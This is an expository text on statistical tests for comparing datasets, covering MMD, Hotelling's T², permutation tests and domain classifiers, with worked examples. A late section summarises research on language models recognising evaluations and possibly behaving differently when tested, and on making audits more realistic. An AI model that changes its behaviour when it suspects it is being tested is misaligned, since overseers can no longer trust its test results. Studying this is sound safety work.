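Fitting the classifier means choosing the coefficients that minimise the average log loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the truth. Suppose the two datasets are equally large and all coefficients are zero, so every patient gets a probability of 50%. The slope of the loss with respect to bⱼ is then a quarter of the difference between the two means of feature j. These means are 0 for both features, so both slopes are 0. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a point with no slope is its minimum. The best coefficients are therefore zero, and the best classifier of this kind does no better than a coin toss. On real samples, the fitted coefficients would differ slightly from zero, but only by chance.

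Replacing the straight lines with curves doesn't help, because the slope for any curve depends on the difference between its average values in the two datasets, and those averages are equal whenever the marginals are. A model that adds a curve in x₁ to a curve in x₂ can detect a difference in spread, which the plain regression misses, but detecting this joint difference requires a term for the product x₁x₂. With that term, the regression would learn a coefficient of −4.44 and reach the maximum accuracy of 79.5%.

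The regression-based balance test that Kerwin and colleagues studied has the same limitation, because it compares the features' means and not their joint distribution.

Decision trees can represent the difference but may have difficulty finding it. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and a first split on x₁ or x₂ seems useless because it leaves equal numbers of training and evaluation patients on each side. x₂ becomes informative only after a split at x₁ = 0. Among patients with positive x₁, x₂ is positive for 79.5% of the training patients and 20.5% of the evaluation patients. This probably explains why *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) reports weak results for random forests, which combine many trees, as well as for feature-by-feature KS tests, in simulations where a correlation changed sign.

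*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests comparing explanations of a model's predictions instead of the features. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and illustrates them with a linear model and two normal features whose dependence changes while their marginals do not. For the score x₁ + x₂, the Shapley value of x₁ is

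(1 + ρ/2) × x₁ − (ρ/2) × x₂.

The Shapley value of x₁ has a variance of 1.22 in the training data and 0.14 in the evaluation data, so even a single-column test would detect the change. But computing it requires the expected value of each feature given the other, so the researcher must already have estimated how the features depend on each other in each dataset. A simpler kind of Shapley value ignores that dependence. For this model it equals x₁ itself, which has the same distribution in both datasets, so comparing its distributions would not reveal the change.

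### Why checking every pair is not enough

An obvious remedy is to compare correlations as well as single features. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes two drift detectors by Agrahari and Singh that do this for successive windows of data. One uses Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from ranks, and the other uses Kendall's, which depends on how often two examples come in the same order on both features. Either would quickly find a correlation that changed from +0.8 to −0.8. The paper's criticism is that such detectors can raise false alarms when a spurious correlation shifts. But for a test of whether P = Q, these alarms are correct, because a spurious correlation is still part of the joint distribution.

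Correlations do not fully describe the relationship between even two features. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let a fair coin toss decide whether x₂ equals x₁ or −x₁. Then x₂ is also standard normal, and its correlation with x₁ is zero, just as if the two were independent. But every point lies on one of two diagonal lines, so a scatter plot would immediately show the difference from a dataset with independent features.

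Comparing the full joint distribution of every pair would catch that case, but differences can also appear only in groups of three. Suppose that three features each take the value +1 or −1. In the evaluation data they are independent, so all eight combinations are equally likely. In the training data their product is always 1, which leaves four equally likely combinations:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
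| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each column contains two +1s and two −1s, so each feature is +1 half the time, as in the evaluation data. Any two columns contain each of the four possible pairs exactly once, so every pair of features also has the same distribution in both datasets, with zero correlation. A logistic regression could not distinguish the datasets even if it included the product of every pair of features.

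The difference shows when all three features are considered together, because any example whose features have a product of −1 must come from the evaluation data. Guessing "evaluation" for those examples and "training" for the rest is right for every training example and half of the evaluation examples, or 75% overall.

The construction extends to any number of features. If 20 features of this kind always have a product of 1, any 19 or fewer of them have the same joint distribution as independent features. Checking larger groups also takes many more tests, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A Bonferroni correction for the pairs alone lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00026.

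Multivariate tests can also miss joint differences. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, proved that when the features vastly outnumber the examples and are not too strongly dependent, several popular multivariate tests have no useful power against differences that leave the joint distribution of every pair of features unchanged.

### How often dependence changes on its own

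These examples are artificial, and real datasets may rarely differ in this way. Rolke (2025) gives a geometric argument for this in *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data*. Splitting two features at their medians puts patients into four groups. If the evaluation data contain extra patients who are high on both features, and neither marginal changes, they must also contain that many extra patients who are low on both and that many fewer in each of the two mixed groups. Because this pattern is rather specific, Rolke expects real differences to show up in at least one marginal more often than not, though he accepts that the situation is harder with many features. His expectation is reasonable, but he does not support it with a count of real datasets.

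Processes that change correlations often change the marginals too. Suppose that two measures of illness are independent and standard normal among all patients, and that one hospital treats everyone while another admits only patients for whom the two add up to more than 1. Among admitted patients the correlation is about −0.62, because someone with a low value of one measure must have a high value of the other to get in. But the mean of each measure is also 0.92 standard deviations higher, and a t-test would usually detect that with about 20 patients from each hospital. Similarly, in a stock market crash, share prices that normally move separately tend to fall together, but daily price changes also become larger, so the marginals shift too.

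Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that combining many univariate tests with a Bonferroni correction detected shifts in images about as well as multivariate tests. However, their best univariate results came from testing the outputs of an image classifier, each of which depends on all the pixels. Testing these outputs one at a time can still detect changes in how the pixels combine, just as testing the score x₁ + x₂ can detect changes in how x₁ and x₂ combine.

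Brain imaging provides some of the best evidence that correlations between features change between sites. Differences between scanners affect measurements, so researchers who pool scans usually correct for the scanner first. A common method, ComBat, aligns the mean and variance of each feature across sites. *RELIEF*, which proposes a later method, explains that ComBat estimates these corrections for each feature separately. ComBat therefore leaves the correlations between features largely unchanged.

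Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, examined what remains after this correction. They used scans of 505 people at 64 sites from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with the thickness of the brain's outer layer measured in 62 regions. They chose an early phase of the study because its scanners varied a lot, so the results show a severe case. They trained random forests on half the people to recognise scans from Siemens machines and tested them on the other half, repeating this 100 times. Before the comparison, they removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis.

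| Data | Median AUC for recognising Siemens scans |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.89 |
| After ComBat, which aligns each feature's mean and variance | 0.66 |
| After CovBat, which also aligns covariances | 0.46 |

After ComBat, a table comparing the mean and standard deviation of each region would have shown little difference between scanners, yet a classifier could still partly tell them apart. Chen and colleagues' method, CovBat, removed this remaining signal, which suggests that it lay mostly in how the regions vary together. Part of it may have been leftover differences in means, because CovBat also re-centres combinations of features. The AUC after CovBat is slightly below chance, probably because they corrected all the data before splitting them. When a correction forces two groups to match overall, a group that is higher by chance in one half of the data must be lower in the other. But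 they report that the results largely held when they fitted CovBat on only part of the data.

They also compared the three largest sites. Most pairs of regions were more strongly correlated at the site with a Siemens scanner than at the other two. Those two used the same model of General Electric scanner, but the left and right halves of the brain were less closely correlated at one of them. ComBat reduced the distances between the sites' covariance matrices by only 20–30%, and CovBat by roughly half. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the classifier, because the sites had only 20 to 23 people each. With 20 people, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

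The same data also support Rolke's reply. Most of the information that identified the scanner disappeared once ComBat had aligned the means and variances, so tests on single features would have detected the original difference easily. *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain* describes a similar result from the ABCD study, a large American study of adolescents, where one analysis found scanner effects in every structural and diffusion measurement it examined. Aligning the covariances also made little difference to the medical task. The AUC for recognising Alzheimer's disease was 0.74 in the uncorrected data, 0.78 after ComBat and 0.79 after CovBat.

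Single-feature tests are therefore most misleading after someone has made the marginals match. ComBat does this deliberately, as does a researcher who standardises each feature separately within each hospital. Standardising this way gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both datasets, so a t-test on the standardised values gives p = 1 however much the hospitals differ.

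Mistakes in preparing data can have the same effect. Suppose a programmer adds a column of blood results to the evaluation data with the rows in the wrong order. The column contains the same values as it would in the right order, so a test on that column alone gives the same result, but patients are now matched with other patients' blood results. Filling in missing values can also weaken correlations. If 30% of the values of x₁ are missing at random and a researcher replaces them with random draws from the observed values, the distribution of x₁ stays the same, but its correlation with x₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.56.

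The dependence between a feature and the outcome can also change, which is a conditional shift if the feature's own distribution stays the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) altered the link between two variables in data generated from a causal model. KS tests on each variable gave p-values well above 0.05 at every step, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far a distribution has moved, stayed far below its alert threshold. But the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell substantially. This simulation shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

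*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) describes univariate tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". Hinder and colleagues advise relying mainly on feature-by-feature methods only when a change in correlations alone is very unlikely or matters little. A researcher comparing raw data from two hospitals can often argue that such a change is very unlikely, since a shift will probably change some feature's marginal distribution as well. That argument no longer holds if the data have been harmonised, standardised by site or imputed.

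## Tests that compare all features at once

A multivariate test compares two datasets on all their features at once and returns a single p-value, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which pairs or triples of features to check. Hotelling's T² compares the datasets' feature means. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of examples within each dataset with the similarity of examples across the two. A domain classifier predicts which dataset an example came from.

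### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's test extends the t-test to several features. It starts from two tables of numbers with the same d columns. Let x̄₁ and x̄₂ be the lists of column means, and let S be the pooled covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together, averaged over the two datasets. Then

T² = nm/(n + m) × (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂).

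With one feature, T² is the square of Student's t statistic. With more, the researcher multiplies T² by (n + m − d − 1)/(d(n + m − 2)) and reads the p-value from an F distribution. The test assumes normally distributed features and equal covariances in the two populations. It gives the same result as the equal-variance regression test that Kerwin and colleagues examined, which predicts each row's group from all the features.

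S⁻¹ weighs the gap between the means against the way the features usually vary together. Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.8 at both hospitals, and patients at the second hospital average 0.2 standard deviations higher on one and 0.2 lower on the other. With 200 patients from each hospital, a t-test on either measurement detects its shift about 52% of the time. T² detects the combined shift almost every time, because it averages about 42 and the threshold for rejection is about 6. This shift is easy to detect because few patients are high on one measurement and low on the other. If both measurements were 0.2 higher, T² would reject only about 46% of the time, slightly less often than a single t-test, because the two measurements usually rise and fall together.

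T² compares only the means, so it can't detect a correlation that changes from +0.8 to −0.8 while the means stay equal. In that case it rejects about 5% of the time, however many patients there are. T² is also undefined when the number of features d exceeds n + m − 2, because S then has no inverse.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed the standard MMD test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). They start from the observation that if two distributions are the same, every function of the data has the same mean under both. If the distributions differ, some function has a higher mean on training examples than on evaluation examples. The MMD is the largest such gap over a set of smooth functions of limited size:

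MMD = max over f of (mean of f under P − mean of f under Q).

The choice of kernel, which scores how similar two examples are, determines the set of functions. The search for the best f then has an exact solution, and the squared gap equals A + B − 2C, the expression used earlier to test for closeness, where A and B are average similarities within P and within Q, and C is the average similarity between them. With n training examples xᵢ and m evaluation examples yⱼ, the unbiased estimate is

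MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) − 2 × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(nm).

The first two sums leave out pairs that match an example with itself, because these pairs always have the maximum similarity and would inflate the within-dataset averages. When P = Q, the estimate averages zero, so it is often slightly negative.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

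where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between two examples. The similarity is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If σ is tiny, no two different examples are similar, and if σ is huge, they all are. The estimated MMD approaches zero either way. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample as a compromise, and they call this a heuristic. Features also need comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distances. Researchers should standardise them using the combined data, not each dataset separately.

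In the two-hospital example, patients at one hospital have either both diabetes and the blood-pressure drug or neither, while patients at the other have exactly one of the two. Two patients from the same hospital match on both features half the time and differ on both the other half. Two patients from different hospitals always differ on exactly one feature. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the median distance is 1, so σ = 1. The similarity is then 1 for patients who match on both features, 0.61 for those who differ on one and 0.37 for those who differ on two. The average similarity within each hospital (A and B) is therefore 0.68, and the average between hospitals (C) is 0.61. This gives an MMD² of 0.155, even though comparing one feature at a time shows no difference.

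This works because the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning the MMD between two populations is zero only if they have the same distribution. The Laplace and Matérn kernels are also characteristic. A linear kernel, which multiplies each feature of one example by the same feature of the other and adds up the products, is not characteristic. Its MMD is the distance between the two populations' lists of feature means, which is zero for the two hospitals. A quadratic kernel captures means, variances and correlations, but no finer details of the distributions' shape.

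With a characteristic kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. At a given sample size, however, Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test is guaranteed to detect every difference. Suppose P is any continuous distribution, and Q picks at random from a million examples drawn from P. Q puts all its probability on those million points, to which P gives zero probability. But about 60% of the time, 1,000 draws from Q contain no repeats, and are then indistinguishable from 1,000 draws from P.

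### The permutation test

The estimated MMD has no standard table of p-values, because its distribution when P = Q depends on P and on the kernel. Researchers usually find the p-value by shuffling the "training" and "evaluation" labels. If the two datasets come from the same distribution, these labels are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the combined examples into groups of the same sizes was equally likely.

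Suppose that the training data contain three values, 1, 2 and 5, and the evaluation data contain 4, 7 and 8. The median distance between the six points is 3, so σ = 3. There are ten ways to divide the six values into two groups of three:

| Division | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 5, 7, 8 | 0.78 |
| **1, 2, 5 and 4, 7, 8 (the real datasets)** | **0.34** |
| 1, 2, 8 and 4, 5, 7 | 0.11 |
| 1, 7, 8 and 2, 4, 5 | 0.11 |
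| 1, 2, 7 and 4, 5, 8 | −0.01 |
| 1, 4, 5 and 2, 7, 8 | −0.01 |
| 1, 4, 8 and 2, 5, 7 | −0.32 |
| 1, 5, 8 and 2, 4, 7 | −0.32 |
| 1, 4, 7 and 2, 5, 8 | −0.34 |
| 1, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 8 | −0.34 |

Two of the ten divisions, including the real one, give a value of at least 0.34, so p = 0.2. The average over all ten is zero, as it should be for an unbiased estimate. With only three examples per dataset, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level.

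Real datasets can be divided in too many ways to list, so researchers draw perhaps 1,000 divisions at random. The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one)/1,001, so it cannot be smaller than about 0.001. *CondRelBench* (2026), a language benchmark, compared texts from PubMed, Reddit and a synthetic source in this way. For each of the three pairs, the p-value after correction for three tests was 0.002997. This is 3/1,001, which suggests that none of 1,000 random divisions had an MMD as large as the real one. The identical p-values therefore don't show which two sources are furthest apart.

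The permutation test remains valid with the median bandwidth, which depends only on the combined sample and so is the same in every shuffle. Choosing the bandwidth that gives the largest MMD invalidates the test unless the researcher repeats the search in every shuffle or chooses the bandwidth on separate data. When patients contribute several rows, each shuffle has to move all of a patient's rows together, as in Liebenberg and colleagues' block permutation test.

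The main practical drawback is the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the sample size. Two datasets of 10,000 examples form about 200 million pairs, and two of 100,000 form about 20 billion. The shuffles can reuse the similarities but have to add them up again each time. For large datasets, Gretton and colleagues offer an estimate that takes less computing because it uses each example only once. It computes a small estimate of MMD² from each group of two training and two evaluation examples, then averages the results. The average approximately follows a normal distribution, so the test needs no shuffling. This estimate is much noisier for the same amount of data, but if more data are available, it can reach a given power with less computing.

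### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier tests whether two datasets differ by trying to predict which one each example came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The researcher takes equally many examples from each dataset, labels them 0 for training and 1 for evaluation, shuffles them together and splits them into two parts, often equal halves. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the labels are unpredictable and the accuracy should be close to 50%.

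With N examples in the part held back for testing, the accuracy under the null hypothesis approximately follows a normal distribution centred on 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). If each dataset has 500 examples and the researcher uses half of them for testing, N is 500 and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. An accuracy above 53.7% is then significant at the 0.05 level. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

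Φ((ε√N − 0.82)/√(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 55% of the time would be significant in 72% of such studies. Reaching 80% power takes about 620 test examples at 55% accuracy and about 15,500 at 51%.

Unlike the MMD, the accuracy has a direct meaning. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) relates it to the total variation distance *d*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With equal sample sizes, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, so an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. The distance may be much larger, because the classifier may not be the best possible one.

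The predictions also help locate the difference. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the odds a classifier assigns to an example estimate the ratio of the two distributions at that point, up to a known constant. With equal sample sizes, a predicted probability of 0.8 for "evaluation" means that examples like this one are about four times as common in the evaluation data as in the training data. Sorting by this probability puts the evaluation examples with few counterparts in the training data at the top. Researchers can then inspect those medical records, images or texts.

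Researchers can find which features differ by inspecting the classifier, for example the coefficients of a logistic regression or the importance scores of a random forest. In Jin and colleagues' schizophrenia data, a classifier would soon learn to use arginine, because labeling only people with a level below 12 μg/mL "external" would be right for at least about 75% of the people in each dataset. They can then remove that feature and train again to see what else separates the datasets. Importance scores can mislead when features are correlated, because a classifier may rely on one and ignore another that has shifted just as much.

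Competitors in data-science contests call this technique adversarial validation. They receive labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and train a classifier to separate the two. If the classifier succeeds, they remove the features that distinguish the test data, or tune their models on the training examples that most resemble it.

A domain classifier can detect only the patterns it is able to learn, so a plain logistic regression misses a reversed correlation. A more flexible classifier can learn more kinds of difference, but it needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the choice of classifier and split as a trade-off between higher accuracy and a larger test set. In their own experiments, they found no clear gain from more flexible classifiers. An accuracy near 50% may mean that the datasets match, the classifier was too simple,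 or it had too little data.

A classifier trained to detect one difference may also miss another. *ConvApparel* (2026) trained classifiers to tell real shoppers' conversations from simulated ones. One classifier, trained on simulated conversations from a language model prompted to act as a shopper, recognised new conversations of that kind perfectly. But it recognised only about 4% of the simulated conversations from a model fine-tuned on example conversations. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's conversations did well on both kinds. Researchers should therefore train a new classifier for each pair of datasets they compare.

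Other faults can make the accuracy misleadingly high. If the datasets differ in size, guessing the larger one every time beats 50%. With the schizophrenia study's 275 training and 356 external examples, that guess would be right 56% of the time, so the AUROC or the average accuracy over the two datasets is a better measure. If the same patient's visits appear on both sides of the split, the classifier can recognise the patient and seem to find a difference between populations that don't differ. A hospital's number format or an identifier column can separate the datasets perfectly without revealing anything about the patients. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes this problem in simulated chatbot users. A classifier that saw the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages identified every simulated conversation, because different chatbots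 had written the replies in the real and simulated data. The researchers then gave it only the users' messages.

Retraining also changes the accuracy, because random starting points and different training samples produce different classifiers. The self-driving paper recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over several training runs, in addition to the uncertainty from the limited test set.

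### Many features, less power

A single test on all features needs no correction for multiple testing, but unchanged features still add noise and make a real difference harder to detect. In the example of two hospitals with 200 patients each and a two-year gap in mean age, a t-test on age alone had a little under 40% power. Hotelling's T² on age and 19 unchanged, independent features has about 12% power, which is about the same as the chance that at least one of 20 t-tests is significant after a Bonferroni correction.

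Kernel tests can also lose power as irrelevant features are added, because the true MMD can shrink and become harder to distinguish from zero. Researchers had often believed that kernel tests avoid this problem. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) traced that belief partly to the fact that the error in the estimated MMD does not grow with the number of features.

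Suppose all features are independent and standard normal, except that one has a mean of 1 in the evaluation data. Using that feature alone, the average squared distance between two examples is 2 within a dataset and 3 between datasets. Adding 99 unchanged features raises the averages to 200 and 201, and the squared distance then varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 28.

The outcome of a simulation therefore depends on how the difference between the distributions grows as features are added. If every feature shifts by the same amount, each new feature adds evidence, and power can stay the same or even improve. Reddi and colleagues note that some earlier experiments used this design without justifying it. They propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant instead, which for shifted normal features means shifting only one. Under this rule, the power of the MMD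 test fell as the number of features rose, at every bandwidth they tried.

The test had the most power with the median bandwidth when the features were normally distributed. Wider bandwidths were better when the features followed Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the test used a Laplace kernel. Bandwidth also had a large effect on power in Zhou and colleagues' simulation with norm-adaptive MMD.

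A non-significant multivariate test, like a non-significant t-test, means only that the test found no difference with this sample size and this kernel or classifier. It does not show that P = Q. This holds even with a characteristic kernel, because the characteristic property concerns the true MMD between the populations, and researchers have only an estimate. To claim that P and Q are close, they need an equivalence test, such as Liu and Gandy's.

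### Images and text

All these tests need examples described by numbers that can be compared meaningfully. Pixels are a poor choice for images because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them without changing what the picture shows. Text has no numeric columns. Researchers therefore usually run each example through a neural network trained for another purpose and use the output of one of its layers, a list of numbers called an embedding. Examples with similar content usually have similar embeddings.

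*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark that requires AI systems to browse the web for answers about Korea, compared 300 verified questions with 100 synthetic ones. A sentence-embedding network turned each question into 384 numbers. A domain classifier trained on these embeddings separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.89, which shows that the synthetic questions differ noticeably from the verified ones. The paper also reports an MMD permutation test on embeddings compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the few combinations of features that vary most. Hotelling's T² on the uncompressed embeddings would have little power to detect a difference, because with 384 features and 400 questions the F distribution has only 15 degrees of freedom in its denominator.

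If two sets of texts come from the same distribution, their embeddings do too, so a significant difference between the embeddings is evidence that the text distributions differ. A non-significant result may mean that the distributions match, but they may also differ in information that the network discarded because its original task did not require it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues showed how much the representation matters. They studied user simulators, which are language models that play the part of a user so that developers can train and test chatbots. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. When they embedded the raw conversations and measured the distance between real and simulated ones, all the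 simulators looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared words and topics, which is plausible because each simulated user pursued a real user's goal.

They then had a language model describe each user's behaviour, such as how the user made requests and reacted to answers, and embedded these descriptions instead. A logistic regression could now tell real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. In coding conversations, the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246 from real users. The divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028, a useful baseline for when there is little or no real difference. Gemini was more enthusiastic than real users, thanked the chatbot more and was less often terse.

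### Benchmark prompts and real conversations

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts, and often use the results to predict how the models will behave with real users. Here the benchmark is the evaluation data, and it is natural to compare it with deployment data, meaning conversations from actual use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With sentence embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 between two benchmark prompts and 0.055 between a benchmark prompt and a real query. These are A and C in the MMD formula, and they would be equal if the two distributions were the same. Similarities based on word frequencies gave nearly the same averages,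 0.18 and 0.057. The MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance also separated the benchmarks from the real queries.

The result is unsurprising, because the benchmarks imitate people who want to cause harm, and most chatbot users don't. Kaur accepts that ordinary conversations are only part of a chatbot's traffic and that the benchmarks might closely resemble real attacks, but knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this. More informatively, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as each was from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). These distances suggest that the benchmarks differ substantially, although Kaur describes them as partly redundant, so a model's result on one may not predict its result on the other.

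Language models that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 12 language models as domain classifiers without training them for the task. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction served a real need or measured the model's performance. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model. Each transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so every model did much better than chance.

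Part of that success may come from differences unrelated to testing. A model worked as an agent, mostly on coding, in about 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the transcripts from real use. Simply labelling every agent transcript as real use and every other transcript as an evaluation gives an AUROC of about 0.60.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores among transcripts from real use, when it should have explained none. Every judge scored the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing the last few messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Comparing real conversations with one model to test transcripts from another may therefore measure the difference between the models. The researchers recommend using real conversations from the same family of models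 as the judge. Where that is impossible, they apply a weak correction modelled on ComBat, which brain researchers use to remove differences between scanners.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to make tests harder to recognise. They studied automated audits, in which one language model invents a situation to see whether another behaves badly. The audited model later read an audit transcript beside a real one and chose the more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time, but the four models tested chose it in only 1% to 14% of pairs.

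The researchers then had the auditing model write several versions of each message and revise them using the audited model's criticism. They kept the version that the audited model rated most realistic, which raised the share to between 6% and 26%. Because the same model helped select the messages and judged the result, some of the improvement may reflect what that model rates as realistic, and a classifier trained on the new transcripts might still easily separate them from real ones.

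## What the tests detected in experiments

Calculating a test's power requires knowing both distributions. Nobody knows them for photographs or customer records, so researchers estimate power by experiment. They change a dataset in a controlled way and count how often each test detects the change.

### Simulated shifts in images

Several later studies build on the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, who used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test images and altered only the test images. They tested between 10 and 10,000 of the altered images against the unaltered validation images at the 0.05 significance level.

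The experiments covered ten kinds of shift. Three added random noise to the images, each at a different strength, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images, again at different strengths. An adversarial shift made small changes designed to mislead a classifier. A "knock-out" shift removed some or all images of one class, and two more shifts combined altered images with altered class proportions. Each shift was applied to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. With five random splits of each of two image collections, this gave 30 comparisons per kind of shift at each sample size.

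An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on shorter summaries of each image. Some summaries had 32 numbers, produced for example by an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Another was the softmax output of a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes, which consists of ten probabilities, one per class. The researchers then ran either a KS test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or one MMD test on all the numbers together.

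KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 test images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Oddly, MMD did best on the output of an untrained autoencoder with random weights, where it detected 61% with 1,000 images. It was not tested on more images because the computation it needs grows so quickly. A domain classifier detected only 21% with 100 images, half of which it needed for training, but 67% with 10,000. A chi-squared test on the image classifier's predicted classes detected only 57% with 10,000 images, because it ignores how confident the classifier was.

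The next table gives the share of comparisons in which each of the two best methods detected the shift.

| Shift | KS on softmax, 100 images | KS on softmax, 1,000 | KS on softmax, 10,000 | MMD on autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
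| Medium | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Large | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Adversarial | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Knock-out of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Only one class, with medium image change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall detection rates depend heavily on which shifts are tested. With 10,000 images, the softmax method detected half of the shift types every time, but it detected weak noise in only 3 of 30 comparisons. A test that rejects 5% of the time by chance would reject at least 3 times in 30 about 19% of the time, so there is little evidence that the method detected weak noise.

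Partial knock-outs are also hard to detect. Removing a tenth of MNIST's zeros lowers their share from about 10% to 9.1%. Even with 10,000 images in each sample, a test of that one proportion at the corrected level of 0.005 would detect the change only about 27% of the time.

### Why single-feature tests kept up

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD overall. On the ten softmax outputs, with 1,000 images, the KS tests detected 70% of shifts and MMD detected 50%. One probable reason is that the KS test uses only the order of the values. If a classifier's confidence typically falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the order changes a lot, but the Gaussian kernel in MMD treats the two values as almost identical.

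Each softmax output also reflects how the pixels combine, and the Bonferroni correction is mild because there are only ten outputs. With two samples of 100 images, the KS statistic must reach about 0.24 to be significant for a softmax output, compared with about 0.32 for one of MNIST's 784 pixels.

Learned summaries can't fully explain the tie, because the two approaches also performed about equally on raw pixels, at 54% for KS and 55% for MMD with 1,000 images. The simulated shifts changed the distributions of individual pixels. Noise widens the distribution of every pixel, rotation puts ink on pixels that are usually blank, and removing zeros, which have hollow centres, changes how often the central pixels are dark.

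None of the ten shifts changed only the relationships between pixels. Such a shift could be created by replacing each pixel of a test image with the pixel at the same position in another test image, chosen at random for each pixel. The images would become meaningless smears, but every pixel would keep its distribution, so KS tests on raw pixels would detect nothing. KS tests on softmax outputs would probably detect the shift, because a classifier is unlikely to give smears the same probabilities as real digits. The result of Rabanser and colleagues is therefore compatible with the examples in which single-feature tests miss changes in correlations.

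Pullu and colleagues reran part of this benchmark in 2026, repeating the MMD test and the KS tests on raw pixels and random projections. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the softmax tests, so the original study's best method has not been checked in this way.

The average results hide differences between datasets and types of shift. With 1,000 images, MMD detected the knock-out shift in 60% of the MNIST comparisons, while the KS methods detected it in at most 27%. For adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images, MMD's detection rate was 7% and the KS tests' was 0%. The softmax method detected adversarial shifts much more often in the original study, probably because those changes aim to alter the classifier's output, which is what the method tests.

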